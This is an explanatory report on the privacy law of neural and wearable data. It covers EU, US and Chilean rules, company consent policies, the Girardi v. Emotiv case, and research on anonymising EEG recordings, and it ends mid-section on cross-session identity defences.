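The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of data, such as data on health, sexual orientation and political opinions, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online. These declarations could name an official's spouse or partner. A name isn't sensitive by itself, but the court held that publishing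 it fell under the stricter rules because readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it.

In a 2023 case about Meta, the court held that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. In 2024 it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even though the customer may be buying them for someone else. A company therefore probably can't avoid the rules by showing that its depression detector is often wrong. These rulings bind companies and authorities across the EU. They also support Solove's warning, since a court that treats a partner's name as sensitive data would have trouble explaining why most other personal data aren't sensitive too.

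The GDPR's list of special categories limits this protection. Neural data don't always count as biometric or health data under the GDPR, although CSIS states that they do. Biometric data are in a special category only when someone uses them to identify a person, and Magee and colleagues note that an inferred emotion or consumer preference may not belong to any special category. Similarly, *Defining neurodata and neurotechnology*, by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, concludes that the status of neurodata under British law will often depend on the purpose of processing and not on the technology.

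The EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Unlike the GDPR, the act counts data as biometric even if it cannot identify anyone. A system that infers emotion from EEG, pulse, gait or radio reflections would therefore qualify, while one that analyses only written text would not. The definition includes intentions, although Magee and colleagues thought the act's protections did not extend to desires and intentions.

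Since February 2025 the act has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The ban itself mentions only emotions, so it less clearly covers a system that predicts, for example, which employees intend to resign. According to the act's introduction, emotions don't include physical states such as pain and fatigue. A cap that warns a lorry driver who is falling asleep is therefore outside the definition, and its maker doesn't need the safety exception.

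The European Commission's non-binding guidelines interpret the exceptions narrowly. Under them, an employer could not justify general monitoring of stress as a safety measure, and a school could not use emotion recognition to track pupils' interest and attention. The act's introduction gives the poor reliability of emotion recognition as one reason for the ban, and the tests on new people support this. But the ban has no accuracy threshold, so it will still apply if detectors improve. In California, by contrast, companies, politicians and unions were still disputing in August 2026 how employers may use brain data (Johnson, 2026, *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?*).

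The EU mostly allows emotion recognition outside work and education but classes it as high-risk, so developers have extra duties. These duties take effect later than the ban. Organisations that use emotion recognition must generally tell the people exposed to it.

The table shows how these laws differ on three inferences that a watch maker draws from pulse and movement. The answers follow the wording of each law, and a court might disagree with some of them.

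| Inference about a customer | Washington | California | Delaware from 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Consent, unless needed for a requested product | Customer can limit its use | Consent, and must be necessary | Explicit consent or another exception |
| Anger | Probably not covered | Not sensitive | Not sensitive | Not a special category, but the AI Act applies |
| Support for a political party | Not covered | Not sensitive | Not sensitive | Explicit consent or another exception |

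The US laws therefore protect inferences about health well but mostly leave out inferences about feelings and opinions, which campaigners for mental privacy worry about most. A company that made the same inferences from EEG would face stricter rules in California and Delaware, because those states treat the EEG data itself as sensitive.

### Proposals and recommendations that bind nobody

The U.S. Senate's *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025* (2025), a federal bill known as the MIND Act, covers both neural data and "other related data", meaning information from the body or behaviour that can reveal mental states or neurological conditions. Its examples include heart rate variability, eye tracking, voice and sleep patterns. The bill would order the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to study how to govern both kinds of data and report within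 a year, including on uses that the law should prohibit even with consent.

The bill contains no rules for companies, although the sponsors' announcement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sens. Cantwell, Schumer, Markey Introduce Legislation to Shield Americans’ Brain Data* (2025), says it would establish a federal standard. Its only prohibition would stop federal agencies from buying or using neurotechnology that handles neural data in ways that conflict with guidance based on the report. If each step took the full time allowed, the prohibition would take effect about two years and eight months after the bill became law. The bill had not become law by December 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

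For now, the main federal protection is general consumer law. Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the FTC can pursue unfair or deceptive practices, which can include how companies collect, use and share neural data. This power is binding and applies regardless of the sensor. In a 2023 policy statement, the FTC also defined biometric information broadly enough to cover most wearable data. But the agency has to act case by case.

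The widest international agreement is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025. Farahany and Ienca helped write the first draft, which used their term "cognitive biometric data". EBRAINS's public guide *Mind Your Mind* (2026) explains that UNESCO now uses "indirect neural data" for information from eye trackers, heart-rate monitors and analysis of facial expressions. The Recommendation therefore still covers more than direct neural recordings. UNESCO asks governments to change their own laws, but the Recommendation imposes no enforceable prohibitions, as Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) points out.

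The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a binding data protection treaty, Convention 108. Guidelines on neural data from the committee that oversees the treaty can influence how countries interpret it but create no duties for companies. The 2019 recommendation on neurotechnology from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, asked governments to safeguard personal brain data. Neither that recommendation nor the OECD's October 2026 paper has legal force.

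The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which gives the European Commission non-binding advice, published a statement on 8 September 2026 that questions whether rules about data or single inferences are enough. *Governing neuro-AI* (Ethics Advice Mechanism) covers whole systems of devices, models, cloud services and business practices that infer a person's mental state, respond to it and then measure the response. For example, a headband app might change its music whenever the wearer seems anxious. Each inference might be harmless and lawful, but months of adjustment could still shape the wearer's habits. The group accepts that many of these capabilities are unevenly developed, and says regulation should be proportionate to what the technology can do now and might plausibly do later.

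## What users agree to, and whether consent can cover later inferences

Many laws that protect neural data or inferences about health let a company proceed once the customer agrees. How well these laws protect people therefore depends on what companies ask customers to agree to, and on whether anyone can meaningfully agree to an inference that no model can make yet.

### What the policies allowed in 2024

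The widest survey is the Neurorights Foundation's *Safeguarding Brain Data* (2024), in which Genser, Damianos and Yuste studied 30 companies that sold neurotechnology directly to consumers, including Muse and Emotiv. They collected each company's privacy policy, terms of service and licence agreement, and excluded documents that covered only its website. From August 2023 they wrote to each company up to three times to ask for missing documents, but only 11 replied. Two researchers coded every document separately, and a third helped settle disagreements.

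| Finding | Companies out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Company appears to have access to customers' neural data, with no meaningful limits | 29 |
| Documents mention neural data | 13 |
| Company can share personal information with third parties in some circumstances | 20 |
| Documents imply that the company sells data | 2 |
| Company states that it doesn't sell data | 4 |
| Customers can withdraw consent | 16 |
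| Customers can have data deleted | 14 |

Genser and colleagues also conclude that 29 of the companies can share customers' data and that more than 85% can sell it. They reach these figures by treating unclear or missing terms as permission. Nine companies' documents were unclear about sharing, and 24 never mentioned selling. Missing terms do leave customers unprotected, since a US company can usually do anything that the law and its own policy don't forbid, but they aren't evidence that any of the 24 sold a recording. The audit covers only what companies wrote, and its publisher campaigns for neural data laws.

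The more solid finding is that customers could learn little about how companies handled their brain recordings. Seventeen of the companies gave them no information about this, and eight had no relevant policy that a buyer could read before paying. Many promised to protect "personal information" but seemed to mean names, addresses and phone numbers. Genser and colleagues compare this to a genetic testing company that explains how it protects customers' credit card details but not their DNA. Several companies offered deletion only to people in places such as the EU or California, where the law requires it. Almost all of the 14 companies that offered deletion could keep some data afterwards, often with the names removed.

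Three Democratic senators, Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey, cited the audit in a 2025 letter to the FTC. According to Fierce Biotech's *Senators call for probe into brain-computer interfaces, neural data collection*, they asked the agency to investigate whether neurotechnology companies were acting unfairly or deceptively, and to make the companies report how they handle data, especially from products that children and teenagers use. The senators insisted that companies get "fully informed opt-in consent" before sharing neural data. They later introduced the MIND Act. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026) points out that the FTC's general power doesn't oblige a company to publish a privacy policy or delete anything.

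### What some sellers say now

Emotiv's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which took effect that July, does not count EEG as "personal information" because EEG on its own "does not and cannot identify you". It also excludes scores that the software derives from EEG and facts such as age, gender, country and education, although a few such facts together can single a person out. But the policy also gives submitting EEG as an example of how Emotiv collects protected health information, which it defines as individually identifiable, and this is hard to reconcile with excluding EEG from personal information.

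Customers who accept Emotiv's licence agreement let the company use their EEG to provide and improve its service and for "scientific and historical research purposes". Some apps let them opt out, but Emotiv then restricts the service. Emotiv needs a person's explicit consent each time it shares their individual recordings with an outside researcher, while it can share data pooled from many people without asking. If a customer closes their account, Emotiv destroys the link between their name and their recordings but may keep the recordings.

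Emotiv uses stored data to build models. Its *A Collaborative Approach to Neurotech Regulation* lists improving its "machine learning models" among the benefits of long-term storage, and says users have given explicit consent. Emotiv's terms may have changed since 2025, because its *Cookie Policy* (2026), in force since August, refers customers to a separate policy on consumer health data. The *Cookie Policy* also promises never to use EEG to target advertisements.

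At the time of the audit, Muse's policy let customers choose whether to join a research programme that shared their EEG, without names, with third parties. Muse deleted personal information when a customer closed their account, but it could keep using de-identified data. It could also transfer personal information to a new owner in a merger. These terms cover one of the largest EEG collections in the world. Hanley and colleagues report that Muse has begun to put foundation models into its headbands, for sleep and other uses.

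Meta collects much less from its wristband in normal use. According to Meta's *Wrist Input Privacy Notice* (2026), in force since 24 September, software on the band turns muscle signals into commands. But a customer who reports a bug may have to perform gestures or write particular words, and the band's recordings then go to Meta's servers, linked to the customer's account. Meta keeps them until the customer deletes them or the account, and can use them to develop its products. These recordings are more useful to Meta than an ordinary day's signal would be, because decoders are trained on recordings of known words.

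Some newer sellers ask for consent more carefully. According to Neurable's *Terms of Service*, accepting the terms is not consent to the collection of neural data, and the company asks for that consent separately in its app. NextSense, which sells earbuds that record EEG, shares identifiable data with third parties only if the customer opts in or the third party is a service provider, according to *How we keep your data safe*. But NextSense uses aggregated, anonymised data to improve its products, and Neurable's *Privacy Policy* allows Neurable to share such data with third parties. Customers therefore often lose control over their recordings once the company anonymises them.

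### Girardi v. Emotiv

A case against Emotiv in Chile tested this arrangement. According to the Chilean Supreme Court (2023), Guido Girardi bought an Insight headset from Emotiv's website and received it on 21 March 2022. To record his brain activity, he had to create an account in Emotiv's cloud and accept its terms, then install its software and accept them again. His free licence didn't let him export or import recordings, and he decided not to pay for the "PRO" licence. He made recordings anyway, then learned that Emotiv had stored all of them in its cloud.

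Girardi asked the courts to make Emotiv rewrite its privacy policy for Chile, stop selling the Insight there until it did, and delete his data. He argued that storing his data exposed him to risks such as re-identification, hacking and commercial reuse. He also objected that Emotiv kept brain data for research even after a customer closed their account.

Emotiv replied that he had expressly consented to all this, and that the risks he complained of were hypothetical and common to any online service. It said he could have withdrawn his consent at any time, but never asked to and didn't answer the company's emails. Emotiv also said its research used only completely anonymised data, which count as statistics under Chilean law and so fall outside the data protection act.

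An appeal court rejected Girardi's claim in May 2023, but the Supreme Court overturned that decision on 9 August, relying on a Chilean law about scientific research on human beings. The law requires researchers to tell participants the purpose, benefits and risks of a study, get their express consent, and ask again if the terms change significantly. The court held that Emotiv had overlooked this requirement in its argument about anonymous statistics, because research needs the person's consent whether or not the researcher later removes the name. It also held that Emotiv needed specific consent that stated the purpose of the research, and could not infer it from what someone had accepted as the buyer of a device.

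The court ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored from Girardi's use of the headset. The court refused his other two requests and instead told the health and customs authorities to examine the product. Thomson Reuters Foundation reported that the decision was unanimous and quoted Rafael Yuste calling it "a real foot in the door for future brain jurisprudence".

The ruling against Emotiv may have a narrower effect than Yuste suggests. In explaining why Emotiv had violated Girardi's rights to mental integrity and privacy, the court cited the sale of the Insight without all the necessary authorisations and without a review by the health authority. But the health authority had already told the courts that the device needed no authorisation. Stanford Law School reports that the authority reached the same conclusion in 2024 because Emotiv doesn't sell the Insight for diagnosis or treatment.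 So the court required a review that, under existing rules, no health agency had to carry out. A bill that would fill in the details was still before the Chamber of Deputies in April 2026.

Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino, in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, think the court could have gone further and classed brain data as sensitive under the existing data protection law. They criticise Emotiv for giving only generic information about future uses, and say customers had to accept its contract to use the device properly. They also say that what the company called anonymisation was pseudonymisation, which replaces a name with a code.

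The ruling doesn't seem to have changed Emotiv's general practice much. Emotiv's 2025 policy still treats accepting the licence agreement as consent to research use, the kind of consent the court had rejected two years earlier. Emotiv may treat Chilean customers differently, and the court ordered it to delete only Girardi's data.

### The argument that consent fails

Girardi's case concerned research that Emotiv could have described to him. A more general argument is that consent can't work even if a company is honest. People have to know what their data are for and what the risks are in order to consent, but later models can draw inferences from stored recordings that nobody foresaw. On this view, agreeing to a sleep headband's terms today can't authorise whatever a model might infer from the recordings in ten years. Refusing doesn't help either, according to this argument, because a model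 trained on volunteers also works on people who never agreed.

Consent requires knowledge, though the law doesn't demand complete knowledge. A patient can consent to an operation without knowing exactly how it will turn out, provided the surgeon explains the purpose and the main risks. Many headset buyers were told less than that, since 17 of the 30 companies in the audit explained nothing about brain recordings. Choice also matters. A customer who first sees the terms after paying several hundred dollars will probably accept them.

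People often can't foresee the exact inference a model will later make from their data, but they can usually foresee the kind of inference. UK Biobank's volunteers couldn't have known that a model would use their wrist movements to predict Parkinson's disease. But they had agreed to health research in general, and a prediction about their health falls well within that. A headband company can already warn its customers that someone may one day use their recordings to estimate their health, age or identity.

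Foundation models make such a warning less useful because they make so many more inferences possible. Hanley and colleagues describe BrainWave, a model that developers adapted to detect early Alzheimer's disease with only five examples, and ADHD in children with fewer than ten. Detectors like these often do much worse on new people than first reported. Even so, when a new inference needs only a handful of examples, "we may estimate your health" could mean almost anything, and a customer can't judge what they are agreeing to.

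Recordings persist because companies choose to keep them. A company could delete raw EEG every night after working out the sleep stages. Bía, which makes a sleep mask, told customers in the audit that it keeps their data for "an indefinite period" after they leave, and IDUN Technologies set no time limit on keeping the anonymised data from its earbuds. Deleting a recording doesn't undo any model training already done with it, and in some experiments an attacker could tell from the model whose recordings had been used to train it.

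Models trained on volunteers' data can also work on other people, and the evidence for this is strongest for muscle signals. According to VR & AR Wiki's *Meta Neural Band*, Meta collected recordings from about 200,000 consenting participants, and the band works for new users without calibration. Health detectors work less well on new people, though some remain usable. A volunteer who agrees to help train a depression detector therefore also helps a company assess other customers, and can't consent on their behalf.

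However many volunteers a company uses to train a headband's detector, it still needs a recording of another person to use the detector on them, so someone who never wears the headband is safe from it. Refusing to be recorded fails to protect people mainly when they can't avoid being measured, as with radio sensing in somebody else's home or a sensor cap that an employer requires, or when the company already holds recordings they made for another purpose.

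The argument therefore works against a single broad agreement that covers every later use, but not against consent to a particular inference. For example, a customer who turns on a "brain age" feature knows roughly what it will estimate, though perhaps not how unreliable the estimate is.

### Consent standards in the state laws

State laws increasingly reject blanket agreement. Colorado requires companies to get explicit consent before processing sensitive data and expects them to renew it regularly, according to Cooley's *Unlocking Neural Privacy* (2025). Connecticut also requires consent. California lets businesses start processing data without consent but gives customers a right to limit some uses. Montana requires express consent, but its act covers few headband companies. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) describes an Alabama bill, HB 263, that would require express consent before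 a company discloses or transfers neural data.

Vermont's S.71 has one of the stricter tests. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, and unambiguous", so accepting general terms of use doesn't count, nor does agreement obtained through a misleading design. Selling the data requires separate consent. Even with consent, a company may process neural data only if this is "reasonably necessary" for the purposes for which it collected them. A meditation app that used its customers' EEG to develop an unrelated product would therefore probably break the law, even if every customer had ticked a consent box. Companies must also write a risk assessment, which the attorney general can demand during an investigation.

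Cooley identifies two uncertainties in the Vermont rule. The first is whether a company that sells a focus-training app may use customers' EEG to train the model behind the same app. This use is arguably necessary because the model is the product, but a customer could reply that the app already works without their data. The second, more important uncertainty is whether a company could announce from the start that it collects EEG partly to license it to others, then argue that licensing is necessary for that purpose. If a court accepted this argument, companies could avoid the rule's restrictions by listing such purposes in advance.

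Companies can address much of the concern about unforeseen inferences by asking for consent again for each new purpose. A company that develops a dementia detector in 2030 can write to its customers and run the detector only on the recordings of those who agree. Deleting the link between names and recordings protects people from some kinds of misuse, but it also prevents them from refusing new uses, because the company no longer knows whom to ask. People also tire of repeated requests and may agree without reading them.

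### Protections that rely less on consent

Deletion rights let people change their minds, but people have to remember to use them, and the rights may not cover copies the company has already shared. Regulators can sometimes require much more than a customer's deletion request usually achieves, including the deletion of trained models. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

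Processing data on the device avoids the problem of later inferences almost entirely, because the company has no recordings to run a new model on. Emotiv reasonably argues that storing data for a long time is "an integral part of the value" it provides, for example by tracking the progress of a disease, but the recordings could stay on the customer's own computer. The bigger limitation is that the device may still send its conclusions to the company, and an insurer would find a nightly stress score more useful than raw EEG.

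Bans protect people who can't freely refuse. An employee whose manager offers a headband may feel unable to say no, so the EU bans emotion inference at work whatever the employee agrees to. The United States has no such federal ban. Davis Wright Tremaine found no major seller that explicitly forbids using its devices' outputs in decisions about jobs or insurance. A disclaimer that a score is not a medical diagnosis wouldn't stop an insurer from asking for the score or a court from ordering its disclosure. But bans only work for uses that legislators have thought of, so they too can fail to cover inferences nobody foresaw.

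Medical researchers have dealt for decades with how to get consent for future uses they can't yet specify. Under broad consent, participants agree to a described field of future research, and an ethics committee usually checks each project. Under dynamic consent, participants use an online account to accept or decline each new project. Broad consent suits a biobank that people trust and that answers to outside reviewers. A headset company could adopt broad consent without the oversight, which would leave its customers accepting general terms again. Dynamic consent may fit these companies better, since their customers already have accounts and apps.

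Another approach gives the company duties that no contract can remove. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposes treating companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries", with duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty similar to those of a doctor or lawyer. Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company can't be loyal to its users when it also owes duties to its shareholders. Doctors who run businesses face a similar conflict, so the objection isn't decisive. But a court would need to decide what loyalty means for a company that profits from the data its headbands collect.

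### Applying the protections to Girardi's headset

The table shows how the main protections might have changed Girardi's situation, assuming each had applied to Emotiv in 2022.

| Protection | What it would probably have prevented | What it would have left |
|---|---|---|
| Separate consent for each purpose | Research use, if he had refused | Storage in the cloud to run the service |
| Vermont's "reasonably necessary" rule | Research unrelated to the headset, even with his consent | Perhaps training to improve the headset, and any use of properly de-identified data |
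| Right to deletion | Further storage, if he had asked and the right covered recordings without names | Research already done |
| Processing on the device | Cloud storage, and research on his recordings | The charge for exporting them |
| Ban on emotion inference at work | Nothing | Everything he complained about |
| Broad consent | Research outside the field he had agreed to | Projects within it that he knew nothing about |
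| Dynamic consent | Any project he declined | Storage in the cloud |

Separate consent comes closest to what the Chilean court required, and Emotiv could have offered it easily. In its 2025 policy, the company already promises to explain the purpose of each outside experiment and ask for explicit consent every time, but it doesn't do the same for its own research. Broad consent would probably not have satisfied the court, which required consent to a stated research purpose.

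If Emotiv had applied the account rules in its 2025 policy, Girardi would have had to request deletion of his recordings before closing his account. Closing the account would have destroyed the link between him and the recordings. Emotiv would have kept them but could no longer have identified which were his, even under a court order. The ruling gave him more than those rules would have, because it covered all the information stored from his use of the device.

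Vermont's rule might have limited Emotiv's research the most, but Girardi couldn't have enforced it, because only the attorney general can. Through June 2029, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if it can be fixed.

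## Whether neural and wearable data can be anonymised

Most privacy laws stop protecting a recording once its holder has anonymised it, so companies and researchers have an incentive to claim that their data is anonymous. Suppose a clinic records a patient's wrist movement for a week, taking 80 readings a second on each of three axes, or about 145 million numbers in all. It replaces the patient's name with a code and keeps the key that links codes to names. Whether the file is now anonymous depends on which law applies and often on who holds the file.

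### The US health rules

HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy, covers hospitals, insurers and the firms that work for them, but not a watch company that deals directly with its customers. Hallaj and colleagues describe its two ways to de-identify a record. The simpler one, Safe Harbor, is to remove 18 listed items, such as names, addresses and phone numbers. The clinic would have to delete the watch's serial number and the calendar dates, but it could keep the time of day and number the days from 1 to 7. The clinic must also not know of any way to identify the patient from what remains.

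The list includes "biometric identifiers", but its only examples are fingerprints and voiceprints. Hallaj and colleagues say that institutions differ on what they count as identifying, and that researchers have traditionally not counted fitness-tracker data. If it isn't counted, the file passes, even though it still contains every step the patient took. The file would fail if raw wrist motion were treated as a biometric identifier, as Nebeker and colleagues treat it.

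The other way is to have an expert certify that the risk of re-identification is very small, considering who will receive the file and what else they could reasonably obtain. The rule sets no numerical threshold. An expert could point out that in the US survey of walking, the best model picked the right person only 5.2% of the time on a later day, and needed a labelled recording to do so. That evidence would probably be enough to share the file with a university, but it shouldn't be enough to share it with an employer that has named recordings from its own wellness programme.

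### The European test and EDPS v SRB

Under the GDPR, data are personal if somebody could identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used", taking into account cost, time and available technology. The regulation does not list items to remove to make data anonymous. Replacing a name with a code is pseudonymisation, and the file remains personal data for a clinic that holds the key linking codes to names.

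Lawyers long disagreed about whether such a file is also personal data for a recipient without the key. The EU's Court of Justice answered this question in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It sent some of the comments, labelled with codes instead of names, to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the board should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

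According to *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines* (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026), the court held that pseudonymised data are not automatically personal data for every recipient. But it judged the duty to inform people from the position of the board, which could identify them. The clinic would therefore have to tell its patients who will receive their files, even if a recipient could never identify the patients.

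In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together EU data protection authorities, published a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which applies the ruling. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that, under the draft, whether data are anonymous depends on who holds them and what that holder can realistically do, rather than on the data alone. According to PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026), the draft also addresses re-identification by inference. This matters for body signals because estimates of age or sex can narrow the search for a person's identity.

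Under this test, the wrist file is personal data for the clinic. It is probably anonymous for a university that has no key, no named recordings and no realistic way to get either. It is probably personal data for a watch company that holds months of the same patient's movements under their name. If the clinic posts the file on the web, it has to consider whether anyone who downloads it, including the watch company, could identify the patient.

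A recipient's means of identifying people can also include data that others hold. Chatzitheodorou (2026) notes in *It's all 'relative'* that a laboratory can refuse to give a genomic dataset to the relatives of the people in it, but somebody else may still use the relatives' DNA to identify those people. Similarly, keeping the file away from the watch company doesn't help much if the recipient could buy recordings from that company.

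Companies can face large fines for treating data as anonymous when they are not. Italy fined the health-data company IQVIA €7 million for this, according to Hennis (2026) in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*

### The proposal to change the EU definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. One of them would have amended the GDPR to say that information isn't necessarily personal data for one organisation just because another could identify the person. The EU's data protection authorities opposed this in February 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the European Data Protection Supervisor said the changes "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

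On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents national governments, sided with the critics and adopted a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition. The position would add wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person counts as identifiable, and some exemptions for scientific research, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Talks can begin only after the European Parliament agrees its own position. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. The package was still a proposal in mid-November.

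The existing definition therefore applies in December 2026, and so does the ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, because the court was interpreting that definition.

### The US state definition

State privacy laws, including those of California, Colorado and Connecticut, define de-identified data similarly. It must not be reasonably possible to use the data to infer information about an identifiable person, or to link the data to that person. The company must also take reasonable steps to keep it that way, promise publicly not to re-identify anyone, and bind recipients by contract to the same rules. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes the purpose of de-identification as legal rather than technical, and the last two conditions illustrate this because they are promises.

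Suppose a watch company holds the same kind of file about a customer. If it also keeps the original under the customer's name, it could match the two almost perfectly, so the file should fail. If it deletes the original, the file may pass, though later recordings from the same customer would weaken the case. If the company posts the file for anyone to download, it also has to bind people it has never met. Licence terms might be enough, but they would be difficult to enforce.

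| Test | Who holds the file | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA's list of 18 | Clinic | Probably, without dates and serial numbers |
| HIPAA's expert | Clinic | Depends on who will receive it |
| GDPR | Clinic with the key | No |
| GDPR | University with no key or named recordings | Probably |
| GDPR | Watch company with the patient's named recordings | Probably not |
| US state laws | Watch company that keeps the named original | Probably not |
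| US state laws | Buyer bound by contract, with no named recordings | Probably |

If a file legally counts as anonymised, its holder can usually keep it indefinitely and run a Parkinson's detector on it without anyone's permission. The patient can't demand its deletion, and under HIPAA this is true even when the clinic still has the key linking the file to the patient.

### Coarser data and added noise

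A data holder can also make identification harder by changing the data, most simply by removing detail. A common target is k-anonymity, which *Explaining k-anonymity* (Rijo, 2026) defines as hiding each person in a group of at least *k* people whose records share the same indirectly identifying details.

For example, the clinic could replace the week of movement with one word for each day: low, medium or high. There are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible weeks, so 10,000 patients would share each pattern with about four others on average. Some patterns would still belong to only one person, and the clinic would have to drop or merge those. With ten levels a day there would be ten million possible weeks, and many patients' patterns would be unique again. Even with three levels, a doctor could learn nothing about tremor or gait, which are the main reasons to record the wrist at 80 readings a second.

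Summaries that keep more of the useful information can also reveal who the person is. In *NeuroPriv*, Gomasta, Chhaglani and Shenoy (2026) reduced each window of EEG to 17 numbers, mostly the strength of brain rhythms and the differences between the left and right sides of the head. The recordings came from 36 people, before and during mental arithmetic. From these numbers, one classifier told arithmetic from rest 78.8% of the time, and another identified the person 69.2% of the time, compared with 2.8% by guessing.

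The researchers then tried two simple defences on these summaries. One added random noise to every number, and the other blanked out the eight numbers most informative about identity, age and sex. The table compares balanced accuracy before and after each of these defences and NeuroPriv, their own method.

| Defence | Arithmetic or rest (chance 50%) | Identity (chance 2.8%) | Sex (chance 50%) | Age group (chance 33%) |
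|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60.8% → 60.2% | 71.8% → 59.4% | 69.1% → 63.3% | 32.2% → 41.5% |
| Blanking eight numbers | 60.8% → 60.8% | 71.8% → 51.8% | 69.1% → 66.4% | 32.2% → 36.3% |
| NeuroPriv | 78.8% → 78.1% | 69.2% → 20.6% | 85.8% → 56.3% | 78.9% → 46.7% |

Noise and blanking did little harm to performance on the intended task, but the classifier was not much better than guessing even without them. Identification still worked more than half the time.

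The starting scores differ because the researchers split the data differently for NeuroPriv. Age inference started at chance in one split and at 79% in the other, probably because the second split had the same people in the training and test data, so a model could get their age right by recognising them. If so, part of NeuroPriv's success at hiding age and sex comes from hiding identity.

### Training a network to remove identity

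NeuroPriv takes the 17 numbers, multiplies every pair of them together to get another 136, and feeds all 153 into a network called an encoder, which produces a new, shorter list. During training, four small classifiers read this list. One tries to detect arithmetic, and the others try to infer identity, sex and age. Each classifier learns to reduce its own errors, while the encoder learns to minimise

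*L*(task) − λ₁*L*(identity) − λ₂*L*(sex) − λ₃*L*(age),

where each *L* is a classifier's error and each λ sets how much that secret matters. The encoder therefore helps the first classifier and hinders the other three. After training, the device sends out only the new list.

Gomasta and colleagues sensibly trained new classifiers to identify people from the released lists, instead of reusing the ones the encoder had learned to defeat. These still identified people about seven times as often as chance. The test used one laboratory dataset, which had no recordings from a later day. The method also limits what anyone can do with the data, since a list designed to detect mental arithmetic may be useless for studying epilepsy.

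In *Task-Preserving EEG Anonymization Using Latent Feature Masking*, Mehlman and Narayanan aim to anonymise EEG recordings so that the released data still looks like EEG. Their system, SAFE, compresses each recording into a set of features, a second network sets some of them to zero, and a decoder rebuilds an EEG signal from the rest. The choice of features is partly random, which makes the masking harder to reverse. SAFE is trained to produce signals that let one classifier perform the intended task but prevent another from identifying the person.

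The researchers tested SAFE on four public datasets against two kinds of attacker. The first had only unprotected EEG to compare with the protected recordings. The second could also run their own data through SAFE, as they could if it were a public web service. The table shows how often each kind of attacker identified the right person.

| Dataset | People | Chance | No defence | SAFE kept secret | SAFE open to attackers |
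|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand movements | 105 | 1.0% | 95.6% | 1.7% | 12.2% |
| Pictures, people with and without alcoholism | 121 | 0.8% | 87.6% | up to 2.0% | 14.6% |
| Imagined hand movements | 52 | 1.9% | 99.7% | 3.3% | 64.5% |
| Imagined movements of hands, feet or tongue | 9 | 11.1% | 99.1% | up to 18.6% | 68.6% |

Keeping SAFE secret protects people well but makes the data less useful. Researchers who can't run SAFE on their own recordings have to train on processed signals and test on unprocessed ones, or the reverse. For hand movements, this cut accuracy from 82.8% to between 71% and 75%. With SAFE applied to all the recordings, accuracy was 81.0%, and most other tasks also lost only two to four points. The exception was identifying which kind of picture someone had seen, where accuracy fell from 67.7% to 57.1%. Mehlman and Narayanan did not test an attacker who could examine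 SAFE's inner workings, and their test recordings did not come from a later day than their training recordings.

EEG that hides identity from an existing identification model may still reveal it to a new one. Fuhrmeister and colleagues at Fraunhofer trained a network to rewrite the sleep recordings of 35 people so that an existing model could still recognise sleep stages but an existing identification model could not recognise the sleeper. They kept both existing models fixed. On the resulting synthetic EEG, sleep-staging accuracy fell slightly, from 78% to 76%, while identification accuracy fell from 86% to 3%, which is what guessing would give. But a new identification model trained on the synthetic EEG was right 65% of the time.

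Fraunhofer IDMT describes the aim as recordings that "no longer allow any conclusions to be drawn about the participants". The 65% result shows that this version didn't achieve that. The researchers suggest finding the most recognisable sleepers in advance and leaving them out of a release. That would protect them but could remove the most unusual patients, who may be the ones a medical study needs.

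These recordings are synthetic only in a limited sense, since each one is a rewritten version of a real person's overnight recording. Other groups train a generator on many recordings and release only the new ones it produces. This removes the direct link between each released recording and a real person, but the generator can copy parts of its training data or remove rare signs of disease.

### Hiding identity from one session to the next

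Muhaimin and Nagarajan published the most demanding test of a defence in October 2026. They tried to stop their own attack, which had linked separately released sessions of imagined movement from the same person. They assumed that the laboratory protects both sessions before releasing them, and tested the defence on the same 54 people and on nine from another dataset.

The defence works on the covariance between electrodes, which the attack had used. Each trial gives one covariance matrix, so a person's trials form a cloud of points. These clouds differ between people in centre and shape, and an attacker can learn both.

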